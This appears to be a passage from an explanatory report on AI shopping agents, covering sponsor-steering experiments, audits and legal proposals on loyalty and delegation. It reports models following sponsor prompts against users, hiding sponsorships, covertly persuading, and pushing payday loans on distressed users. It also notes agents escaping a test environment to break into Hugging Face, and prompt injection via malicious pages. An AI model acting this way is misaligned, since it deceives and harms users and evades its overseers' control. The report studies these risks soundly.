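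### Why one large provider might protect buyers better

A large provider has better information about bad sellers than a small one. Suppose a shop misleads agents by adding a surcharge late in the purchase, and one buyer in 50 complains. A provider whose agent places 10,000 orders with that shop will receive about 200 complaints, enough to see the pattern. A provider with ten orders will probably receive none. The large provider can also spread the cost of a defence over more users, and one update can protect all of them by the next day.

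A large agent provider can also bargain harder. A car-rental company can ignore a small provider that objects to phone-only cancellation, but it is harder to ignore one that brings a third of its customers. A small provider's agent could be honest and still have to accept whatever terms the company offers.

None of these experiments compared a market with one agent to a market with many, so they cannot show which effect is stronger. A larger provider's advantage in detecting bad sellers probably levels off well before it has the whole market. With a tenth of the orders, a provider would still receive roughly 20 complaints about the surcharge, which is enough to investigate. Five or ten large providers might therefore catch most bad sellers and leave buyers less exposed to any one agent's weakness.

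When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, Allouah and colleagues found that the model's preference switched from products in the bottom row to those in the top row. If nearly everyone used that agent, an update like this would change many shops' sales overnight, even if the shops had changed nothing.

A provider's bargaining power keeps growing with its size, but the provider could use that power to demand a commission for itself instead of lower prices for its users.

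## Experiments on assistants that steer their own users

In CAVEAT and similar experiments, an honest agent shopped in a marketplace that tried to mislead it. But an assistant's own provider may also have a reason to favour a seller. Researchers studied this in 2025 and 2026 by telling models to promote sponsors and letting people shop with them. The evidence differs for the four main ways a provider could influence its users.

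| Form of influence | Example | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed advertising | A labelled advertisement for a dishwasher appears with the answer | Experiments with people, and an audit of ChatGPT |
| Undisclosed ranking bias | The assistant puts a paying shop first without saying why | Experiments with models and with people |
| Persuasion in conversation | The assistant praises one dishwasher and raises doubts about the rest | Experiments with people |
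| Personalization that exploits weaknesses | The assistant suggests an expensive dishwasher late at night, when this user tends to buy on impulse | Mostly inferred |

### Models with a sponsor

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had 23 models act as a travel site's booking assistant. Each model received a system prompt (standing instructions that the user does not see) that encouraged it, but did not order it, to favour a few airlines that paid the site a commission. The model then had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much. Wu and colleagues chose the sponsors at random in each trial, so a model's preference for a particular airline could not explain the results. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning level and type of customer.

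Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. In a second test, the user had already chosen an airline that was not a sponsor, but every model sometimes suggested a sponsored flight. GPT-5.1 did so in 88% of trials. The table shows how often five of the models recommended the more expensive flight in the first test, and what they left out when they suggested a sponsored flight in the second.

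| Model | Recommends the dearer flight | Hides a price | Omits the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 0% | 37% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 24% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 3% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 0% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 0% | 98% |

A model that did well on one measure could do badly on another. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the more expensive flight least often of these five, but almost never mentioned the sponsorship. Grok 4.1 Fast did the reverse. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers, so checking the facts in an answer would not have revealed the bias.

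The most worrying test involved a user in serious financial trouble. The system prompt told the model to promote payday lenders, which offer very expensive short-term loans, when this was "necessary for the user's benefit". Nine of the ten models shown suggested such a lender at least 60% of the time, while Claude 4.5 Opus did so at most 1% of the time. A model that sometimes goes along with a sponsor can evidently still refuse to promote a harmful product.

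Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated these experiments in *Just Ask for a Table* with ten downloadable models and two older OpenAI models, using 100 trials per model in each experiment. The downloadable models recommended the more expensive flight 47% of the time on average, ranging from 17% to 81%. Two Qwen models released in 2026 had the highest rates, so newer models do not necessarily resist sponsors better. Both OpenAI models mentioned a payday lender in all 200 of their trials.

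Both teams used AI models to classify most of the answers, and the exact percentages depend on which model was used. When Maier and colleagues gave the same answers about flights to three such models, the rate for the more expensive flight was 47%, 65% or 71%. The models' classifications differed even more on whether an answer hid the sponsorship, so the last column of the table above is less reliable than the first.

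These experiments measure how readily models follow a company's wishes, and do not show that models favour sponsors without being told to. Commission size also made little difference to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model on which Maier and colleagues varied it. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the model's recommendation rate by at most seven percentage points. A provider that wants to steer its users would need only a model that follows instructions, even if profit has no effect on what the model recommends.

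Maier and colleagues also found a simple defence: adding a sentence to the user's request that asks the model to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. The rate at which models picked the more expensive flight fell from 47% to 1% in the downloadable models and from 53% to zero in the OpenAI models. Much of the drop probably came from asking for the cheapest flight, because that instruction without the table lowered the downloadable models' rate to 2%. The defence would be weaker for a purchase such as a dishwasher, where noise and reliability matter as well as price. It also fails if the provider leaves a good option out of the table.

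### People shopping with a persuasive assistant

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether such assistants change what people choose. They asked 2,012 American readers of e-books to pick a book, which they expected to receive, from a catalogue of 5,495. A random fifth of the books on offer were "sponsored", so someone who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

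Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to an assistant built on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each of the five conditions had about 400 people.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
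| Assistant told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Assistant told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score for each condition is the average of its participants' scores. A participant's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually promoted, or zero if they noticed no bias.

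Putting sponsored books first had little effect on these shoppers, even in a chat, but persuasion had a very large effect that was similar for all five models. The assistants wrote on average 67 more words about a sponsored book than about other books, and often added caveats about the alternatives. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the assistant cast more doubt on the others. This is only a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics. A user who checks whether the praise is accurate would miss this kind of influence.

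The covert assistant kept about half of the persuasive assistant's gain over chance and roughly halved the detection score. A provider afraid of getting caught might therefore prefer the covert assistant.

### Do labels help?

In the book experiment, labels and a warning roughly doubled the detection score but lowered the share of sponsored choices by only 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Judging by the standard errors, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about one, so labels may help somewhat. The two groups also took part a few weeks apart, which makes the comparison a little less reliable. Some participants may have seen the label and reasonably decided they would enjoy the book anyway.

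People can also overlook labels. AIhub's *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026) describes an experiment in which 179 people did everyday tasks with an ordinary chatbot, one that inserted undisclosed advertisements, or one that labelled its advertisements. Someone who asked for a diet plan, for example, might get a recommendation for a particular calorie-counting app. Half of the people who got labelled advertisements said they had not noticed any advertising language. In the same project's *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), participants did not necessarily think worse of a chatbot that served advertisements, especially when it did not disclose them. A company that labelled its advertisements would therefore lose some goodwill, at least in the short run.

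In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had participants choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of correct choices by over 20 percentage points, while one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. The chatbot had just as much influence when participants were told that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice.

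Salvi and colleagues' label marked a product, while Greubel and colleagues' notice described the adviser's interest. Neither indicated which arguments to distrust. That may be why both had so little effect, although no experiment has yet compared different kinds of label on the same purchase.

### How much do users lose?

The book experiment found less harm than its headline figures might suggest. Participants could give up their book for a dollar, and between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between conditions. After they learned about the promotion, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion conditions. Most of those who had kept a promoted book still wanted it. But books are cheap and a matter of taste, and the experiment covered a single shopping trip. Someone steered to the wrong pension could lose far more and take years to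 find out.

ProMarket describes a shopping experiment that compared ordinary online search with ChatGPT, Gemini and a version of ChatGPT told to steer people towards more expensive products. People with the steering version spent over a euro more on average, from a small budget, and the products they bought had no better Amazon ratings. Those who used ordinary ChatGPT or Gemini also spent more than the search group, so higher spending alone doesn't prove that an assistant was told to steer.

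Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) cites an analysis of 121 randomized trials that found AI about as persuasive as humans, and a smaller analysis with the same result. Greubel and colleagues, however, found paid human advisers less effective than their chatbot. Even if the two are equally persuasive, a salesperson serves one customer at a time and rarely sees the customer's email, while one instruction to a popular assistant could affect millions of conversations on the same day.

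### Using what the agent knows

Models change their advice according to how rich a user seems. In Wu and colleagues' flight test, models recommended the more expensive flight to 64% of users whose job or circumstances suggested wealth and to 49% of poorer users. In tests of GPT-3.5 Turbo, Maier and colleagues found rates of 10% to 15% for a user with $500 and about 90% for one with $200,000. This behavior would let a travel site charge people according to their apparent wealth while showing everyone the same prices. It does not necessarily exploit a weakness, since a more expensive ticket hurts a rich person less.

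The assistants in the book experiment also tailored their descriptions to the reader, and did this far more often for sponsored books. They had only one short conversation to work from, whereas a personal agent may have years of messages and purchases. Those records could show that its user spends more after an argument or has trouble resisting discounts.

None of these experiments gave an assistant that kind of history and measured whether it used it against the user. The fear that agents will do so is an inference from separate findings about tailored arguments, advice that depends on wealth, and loans offered to people in trouble. The inference seems reasonable, but nobody knows how large the effect would be. Personal details also help an honest agent find the right product, so an experiment would have to separate good advice from exploitation.

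### When nobody sees the alternatives

The more of a purchase people delegate, the less they can check.

| What the agent does | What the user sees | What the user could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Lists ten dishwashers | Ten products with prices | A better machine in seventh place |
| Recommends one | One product and the reasons for it | Reasons that don't match the request |
| Asks for approval | One product and the total | A price over the budget |
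| Buys it and reports back | A receipt | A machine that doesn't fit the kitchen |

A list protects users because they make the choice themselves, not mainly because it exposes the bias. In the book experiment, hardly anyone who used the search page could say which books it promoted, yet they chose sponsored books only slightly more often than chance. Even the most persuasive assistant failed to persuade 39% of its users. An agent that places the order doesn't have to persuade anyone, so a biased agent could buy the sponsored product every time.

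A provider can also bias a purchase before the user sees any products. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines assistants that ask mainly about features on which a sponsored product does well. Such an assistant might ask how quiet the dishwasher should be but never mention running costs. Even if the user answers truthfully and the ranking software follows those answers with no information about sponsors, it can still put the wrong machine first. The test used simulated shoppers, so it shows that the method can work but not how well it works on people.

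Few people would repeat an agent's search by hand to check the purchase of a €15 kettle. A second agent could restore some oversight by repeating the search for one order in ten and reporting any better offers.

### Is there hidden steering in real products?

By early December 2026, there was no good public evidence that ChatGPT, Gemini or another leading assistant secretly favoured sellers who paid. The experiments above show that such steering is possible with current technology, but not that any company is doing it. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because the main audits of these products did not test whether payments change the answers.

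In the most relevant audit, researchers used 91 simulated accounts to collect 3,602 disclosed advertisements from ChatGPT, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. The advertisements were clearly separate from the answers, but this does not prove OpenAI's promise that advertisements don't affect the answers.

The audit also found that accounts simulating people from poorer areas saw more advertisements. Each extra $1,000 of median household income lowered the odds of seeing one by about 2%, so a $50,000 difference would lower them by almost two-thirds. The researchers could not say why. Advertisers' choices or differences in the conversations might explain the pattern, so it is not evidence that OpenAI targets the poor.

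In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews 117 real shopping questions, three times each. When ChatGPT recommended products, it expressed a personal preference, such as "my pick", in 79% of answers, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. Such phrasing sounds like advice from a friend and may be more persuasive, but the audit contains no evidence that anyone paid for the picks.

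Undisclosed commercial content already reaches agents through the tools they use. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) checked 101,363 open servers that supply agents with tools and data through the Model Context Protocol. Only 0.57% showed evidence of advertising, but just 9.3% of the 6,499 advertisements examined were explicitly labelled as sponsored. Most of the advertisements that server operators had added were affiliate links, which earn the operator a commission if someone buys. An operator can attach such a link to a result it would have returned anyway, so the link does not prove that the ranking is biased.

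These operators are outside companies, not the assistants' providers. But whether a label reaches the user depends on the provider's model, and Pouryousef and colleagues did not measure how often labels get through. They propose a standard marker for paid results that the user's app would display regardless of what the model writes.

### Testing with matched requests

An auditor could look for hidden steering with the test proposed after the taxi case. The auditor would send an agent pairs of requests that differ only in which of two equally good shops pays the provider.

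Suppose the auditor runs 400 such pairs. In 300 of them, the agent picks the same shop both times, so the payment made no difference. In the other 100, its choice changes. If the changes are random, about 50 should be towards the shop that pays. If 65 are, the auditor has good evidence of bias, because chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven in only about one in 280 audits.

When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues repeated a question to ChatGPT, on average only 18% of the products named in either of two answers appeared in both. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the count treated different names for the same phone as different products. An auditor who asked once before a deal and once after it could easily mistake this variation for steering.

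Auditors also have to test the product that people use. Sending questions through providers' interface for software developers is easier, but for the same question, this interface and the ChatGPT website had only 12% of their cited websites in common. To test personalization, auditors also need accounts with realistic histories. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) has AI agents play simulated people based on survey data. It compares results for the same simulated person, so oddities in how the AI plays that person largely cancel out.

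The auditor should record the whole conversation, including the assistant's questions and what it writes about each alternative, because a test of the final ranking alone would miss selective questions and lukewarm descriptions.

The hardest part of such an experiment is changing who profits, because an outsider does not control the provider's contracts. The auditor's access therefore limits what an audit can establish.

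| Access | What the auditor can test |
|---|---|
| Ordinary accounts | Whether a shop appears more often after a publicly announced deal |
| A list of who pays the provider, and how much | Whether paying shops do better than similar shops that don't pay |
| Test accounts on which the auditor can switch payments on and off | Whether a payment changes the recommendation |
| System prompts, training records and the model itself | How the provider produced the bias |

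With ordinary accounts, the auditor needs a comparison group. If a shop's share of recommendations rises from 30% to 38% after it signs a deal, while similar shops rise from 30% to 32%, the deal may account for six of the eight points. But the shop may have cut its prices or improved its product data that month. Turning payments on and off at random would rule out such explanations, but this requires the provider's cooperation or a legal order. The change must also reach every part of the system that uses payment data, and the provider must not treat test accounts more honestly than real ones.

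*OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that users cannot check for subtle bias without access to the training data or the fine-tuning process. This is largely true of a single user, but matched requests can reveal a bias without revealing its cause. This is useful because a provider can create bias in several ways. The method in *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) promotes a brand by adjusting activity inside the model, without a written instruction. An inspector who read only the system prompt would miss this, but matched requests could still show that the brand's payment had changed the answer.

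## Proposals for loyal agents and a right to choose them

A test that catches an agent favouring shops that pay its provider helps users only if someone can then make the provider stop. British consumer law probably already forbids the worst cases. Some lawyers and legislators want to go further, by requiring providers to put the user first or by giving people a right to shop with any agent they like. Others want people to run their own agents.

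The steered purchase described at the start is a good test of these ideas. The agent buys B instead of A, which earns the agent's provider €5 from the seller and costs the user €4, because B is priced €2 higher and is worth €2 less to the user.

### What the law already requires

Meta launched Muse in Britain on 24 November 2026, and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces both consumer and competition law, responded the same day. According to the CMA (2026), the usual rules apply to personal agents. The provider must act in good faith, offer fair terms, and not mislead users or leave out key information.

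Under the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026), a business is responsible for its AI agent just as it is for an employee, even if another company built the agent. For example, a service whose agent looks for the cheapest deal should disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks the results and any links it has with suppliers. A business that breaks consumer law risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) adds that steering people in ways that harm their economic interests is "likely to be unlawful".

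Britain has not passed a special law for agents. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement by the CMA and the regulators for finance, data protection and communications, explains how existing law applies. The four regulators also wrote to ministers in November about what they expect of providers (DRCF, 2026).

If the provider takes the €5 secretly, it has probably broken British law, because it has hidden a link with a supplier and cost the user money. If it discloses the payment clearly, a breach is much less certain, because the user then has the key information and the CMA's example asks for transparency about suppliers without banning payments from them. Labels made little clear difference to what people chose in the book experiment, so most of the €4 loss could remain even with disclosure.

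Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, is stricter. Brokers and other agents owe their clients loyalty, care and obedience. If a buyer's agent secretly takes a commission from the seller, English and American courts will normally make the agent hand it over to the buyer, even if the buyer lost nothing. Under that rule, the provider would owe its user €5. This remedy is practical because the €5 appears in the provider's accounts, while the user would struggle to prove that the other product was worth exactly €2 more to them.

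It is uncertain whether a provider counts as an agent in this legal sense. The software is not a legal person, so only the provider can owe the user a duty, and the provider may describe itself in its terms as only supplying a tool.

### A duty of loyalty

A statute could remove that doubt. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Goodman (2026) traces the idea to the law professors Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain. They wanted online platforms to be "information fiduciaries", with duties to their users like those of doctors and lawyers. A fiduciary must put another person's interests ahead of its own.

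Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, published a draft law for agents in June 2026. He introduced it on 21 July as S. 5051, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026* (2026), or AI AGENT Act. The June text, Senator Warner's office's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), sets these duties for an agent that acts for someone on a large platform:

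- It must not benefit itself at the user's expense or cause harm that someone could reasonably foresee.
- It must follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations.
- It must not use the user's data for advertising, profiling or sale.
- It must act with the care and skill of an ordinarily prudent person.
- It must record its actions as it takes them and show the user the record on request.
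- It must not pass its authority to another company's agent without the user's express permission.

Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, describes the duties in the July bill in similar terms. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, would register providers and could remove those that broke the rules. When setting a fine, it would count each affected user as a separate violation, so a provider that took €4 from each of a million people would face a million violations.

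The argument for a duty of loyalty is that users can't check an agent's work themselves. Clients can't check their lawyers' work either, so the law restricts what lawyers may do rather than relying on clients to be more careful.

The draft would forbid a ranking that costs the user €4 to earn the provider €5. It does not mention commissions, so a provider could apparently keep one that left its user no worse off. The draft forbids conduct that benefits "the custodial user agent", which it defines as the software, but the money goes to the company. A court would probably read the ban as covering the company, and Congress could easily fix the wording.

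Critics can fairly object that loyalty is hard to measure. Goodman points out that shoppers care about price, quality, status and ethics, and that an agent often has to guess how much each matters. An honest wrong guess can look like self-preferencing. In the example, an investigator could show that the user paid €2 too much, because both prices are on record. The provider could dispute the other €2 by saying it thought this user would prefer B. The draft's record of actions would not settle this, since it need not list rejected offers. Goodman adds that nobody can yet get a model to explain its choices reliably.

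One answer is to regulate the payments instead of trying to measure loyalty. If the law banned payments that differ between sellers, the provider would lose its reason to prefer B, and both halves of the loss would disappear. An auditor could find a breach in contracts and bank records without knowing the user's tastes. This rule would not cover a provider that favours its own products or a shop it has invested in, so investigators would still need matched requests for those cases.

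The choice of the FTC as enforcer is awkward too. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. Goodman worries that the bill, especially its registration requirement, assumes a more independent FTC than now exists. A government that decides which agents may operate could favour providers it likes. The draft lets independent bodies certify agents, but the FTC chooses those bodies.

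Davis Wright Tremaine expects the duties to push providers from advertising towards subscriptions or flat fees. A subscription at $20 a month costs $240 a year, which would suit someone who loses €1,000 a year on 250 steered purchases. Someone who makes only 20 such purchases a year loses €80 and might reasonably prefer a free agent that steers them.

The bill was before the Senate's commerce committee in July. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law before then.

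### Consent buried in the terms

Fiduciaries may usually act despite a conflict of interest if the client understands it and agrees. Providers could use this exception by adding a sentence to their terms saying that sellers' payments may affect recommendations, and having users click "accept". According to the field research mentioned earlier, at most 1% of shoppers open such terms. If courts treated the click as consent, the duty would protect hardly anyone.

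Warner's draft, by contrast, prohibits waiving the duties through a contract, terms of service or "any form of user consent". A court must also ignore any terms that conflict with the duties when it decides what a user could reasonably expect.

The draft forbids harm to the user, not payment as such, so it rules out fewer bargains that users would welcome than its breadth suggests. A provider that passed on €4 of the seller's €5 to its user would leave the user no worse off, so nobody would need to waive anything.

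A free agent that keeps the whole €5 is a harder case. Its provider could argue that the user has lost nothing, because searching by hand would have left them worse off. Whether that argument works depends on what the court compares B with, which the draft leaves open. Comparing B with A seems the better reading. Almost any agent is better than an hour of searching, so if B were compared with searching by hand, every useful agent would satisfy the duty and it would not be worth enacting.

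### A right to send an agent

A loyal agent is not much use if shops refuse to deal with it. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, argue that people who may use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an agent they have authorised. The agent would have to identify itself as authorised, and the service would have to disclose which agents it blocks and why. Any restriction would have to address a concrete risk, by the mildest means that works. (One of the authors, Matthew Boulos, works for an AI company, Imbue.)

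Their main argument is that the agent only exercises the customer's existing rights, much as a relative who decides for an unconscious patient exercises the patient's authority. The law has also long protected screen readers and ad blockers, which likewise stand between a person and a website. Goodman cites an older precedent, the 1968 *Carterfone* decision, in which the American communications regulator made the telephone monopoly let customers attach their own devices to its network.

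Pattison and colleagues would let a service restrict agents to prevent fraud, protect other people's privacy, stop illegal purchases or keep its servers running. A support group could keep agents out altogether. Protecting the service's own agent would not be a valid reason, and protecting its advertising income probably wouldn't be either. Under this test, the Chinese banks could still have stopped ByteDance's disguised phone agent. Amazon could insist that Comet identify itself, but would then need evidence of a specific harm to keep it out.

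The comparison with a patient's relative is weaker when an agent's provider benefits from the access. Pattison and colleagues accept that a company may stop customers from lending their accounts to other people, because the borrower gets something for nothing. They think AI agents are different because an agent gains no private benefit from the access. The software itself gains nothing, but its provider may gain data about the shop as well as a €5 commission. They answer that an agent exceeds its authority if it also works for its provider, for example by collecting training data. The right to delegate therefore partly depends on the duty of loyalty, because a shop has a fair reason to refuse an agent that is not really working for the customer.

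Shops also object that the website is theirs. American law doesn't generally oblige a company to help its rivals, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). Pattison and colleagues concede that courts are unlikely to create a right of access by themselves. They want legislation, and suggest that in the meantime the FTC could treat secretly blocking or slowing down customers' agents as a deceptive practice.

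Compulsory access also raises concerns about cost and security. Platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent can generate 20 times as much traffic as a person for the same request. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that agents it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the incident leaves open how far compulsory access would expose platforms to attack. No customer had authorised those agents, so a right to delegate would not have covered them, but a platform can't always tell authorised agents from unauthorised ones in time.

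Senator Warner's bill includes a right of delegation, which his office's *AI AGENT Act* (2026) presents as a way to avoid "a market dominated by a few major players". The draft applies it to platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers, so it would bind Amazon but not a dishwasher shop. It also covers AI services, so ChatGPT might have to admit rival agents. A platform could charge heavy users in proportion to its costs and set security standards. It would have to file those standards with the FTC for publication, give reasons for each refusal and allow the agent's provider a provisional 14 days to fix the problem. The FTC could overrule a refusal, whereas Google appoints the body that hears appeals on Android.

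Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill gives agents a separate way to access the platform and does not address agents that work through the user's own browser, as Comet does. Comet's legal position would therefore still depend largely on the courts.

A right to delegate would not directly prevent any of the €4 loss, because the steered agent had already found A and rejected it. But it would let the user check the same shops with a second agent, which could reveal the €2 difference in price. To recognise the other €2, the user would have to trust the second agent's assessment of quality.

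Without a duty of loyalty, the right could even increase the loss. For the household that makes 40 of its 100 yearly purchases on Amazon, a steering agent that Amazon blocks can cost €4 on each of the other 60, or €240 a year. If Amazon has to let the agent in, the loss can rise to €400. Warner's bill reduces this danger by reserving access for registered agents that owe their users the duties above.

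### When the shop's veto is worth keeping

In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) ask, as economists, whether the platform, the user or a certification scheme should decide if software may operate someone's account, and how that choice affects what each side invests beforehand.

Suppose an agent company could create €10 million of value by spending €6 million to adapt its agent to a travel site. Once the company has spent the money, the site can demand half of the €10 million and threaten to block the agent if the company refuses. That would leave the company with €5 million, less than it spent. The company expects this and doesn't invest, so neither side gains anything. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

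If users could decide for themselves, the site could no longer make that threat. But the agent might cause €3 million of harm to other people, for example by exposing fellow travellers' details. A safeguard costing €1 million would prevent this, but the company has little reason to buy it, because the harm falls on others. (These figures are invented, and simpler than Zhang and Xu's model.)

| Who decides | What the company does | Net gain to everyone |
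|---|---|---|
| The site | Doesn't invest | €0 |
| The user | Invests without the safeguard | €10m − €6m − €3m = €1m |
| The user, if the agent passes a safety test | Invests and buys the safeguard | €10m − €6m − €1m = €3m |

Zhang and Xu call the last arrangement certified delegation. The site has to admit a certified agent but may turn away any other.

The site's veto can still be the best choice. If the harm were €5 million and no test could tell whether the safeguard worked, letting users decide would lose €1 million overall, and it would be better if the company never started. Zhang and Xu expect platform control to work better where the main concerns are secure infrastructure, people's identities, private social connections or harm to third parties. A messaging app fits that description well because an agent would also read friends' messages. The case for delegation is stronger where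 most of the value comes from the efforts of the user and the agent company, as it might in ordinary shopping.

In simulations, Zhang and Xu also found that certification reduced the losses caused by the other two arrangements. They chose the simulation values themselves and do not offer the results as estimates for any real dispute. They mainly study a conflict with the platform on one side and the user and agent company on the other, so their work doesn't help much with a provider that steers its own user.

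### An agent of one's own

Two of Pattison's co-authors, Noam Kolt and Seth Lazar, had earlier written with the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor in favour of "agent advocates", agents that serve their users rather than a platform. Pattison and colleagues apply the idea to the many unfair charges that people put up with because each one is too small to fight. They think an advocate could dispute the charge, find others with the same complaint and help them all leave together.

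Zhang and colleagues propose an agent that would run largely on the user's own device and send out only what a task requires. A dishwasher shop, for example, would learn the width of the cupboard but not who is coming to dinner on Saturday. Two of the paper's authors work for Huawei, which sells phones and would presumably benefit if agents moved onto them.

Running an agent on the user's device gives the user real control only if they can also choose the model, read the instructions for ranking products and refuse updates. A company that updates the software every night can steer an agent on a phone as easily as one in the cloud.

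With an agent like that, nobody collects the €5, so the motive for the whole €4 loss disappears. The agent could also save every offer it rejected, so that the user, or a consumer group they trust, could look through the list and find A.

But an honest agent can still be bad at shopping, as many of the downloadable models in Liu's simulated bookings were. If an agent run at home makes a poor choice in one purchase out of five, and each mistake costs €20, its user loses an average of €4 per purchase, as much as with the steered agent. Better models may soon reduce this loss.

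Cost and upkeep are also a problem. Suppose a suitable computer costs €1,500 and lasts three years, and its owner spends two hours a month fixing the agent when shops redesign their pages. If the owner values their time at €20 an hour, the agent costs €980 a year, almost as much as the €1,000 that steering would have taken. Renting a model from an AI company would save the cost of the computer, but private messages would again pass through that company's servers.

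Security may be the hardest part. An agent run at home has its owner's log-ins but no security team to protect it. If a malicious web page tricks the agent into paying a thief, the owner may not find out until the bank statement arrives. Such agents also worry website operators. Pattison and colleagues describe people using OpenClaw, an agent they can run themselves, to bypass websites' controls through browsers that are already logged in. A senior manager at the social network X threatened to ban users who experimented with this kind of access.

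Warner's draft treats a person who runs their own agent as a provider, so they would have to register with the FTC before using a large platform's agent entrance. The FTC could let them register by filling in a declaration. This seems a reasonable protection for platforms but a nuisance for hobbyists.

People with weaker agents may also get worse deals, for example if a modest model on a home computer has to bargain with a shop that uses the best model on the market. Pattison and colleagues cite early evidence that less capable agents do worse when they negotiate with stronger ones. They mention two possible remedies, a basic agent service for everyone and credentials that would let agents deal only with others of similar ability, but do not expect an easy solution.

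A consumer association could do much of the work of maintaining an agent for its members. If this cost €2 million a year for 50,000 members, each would pay €40 a year. Members could keep their agents' memories and log-ins on their own devices, and the association would earn nothing from sellers. It could also send out security fixes overnight, which few people could manage alone. But one faulty or malicious update could reach every member, so members would need a way to refuse updates or go back to the previous version.
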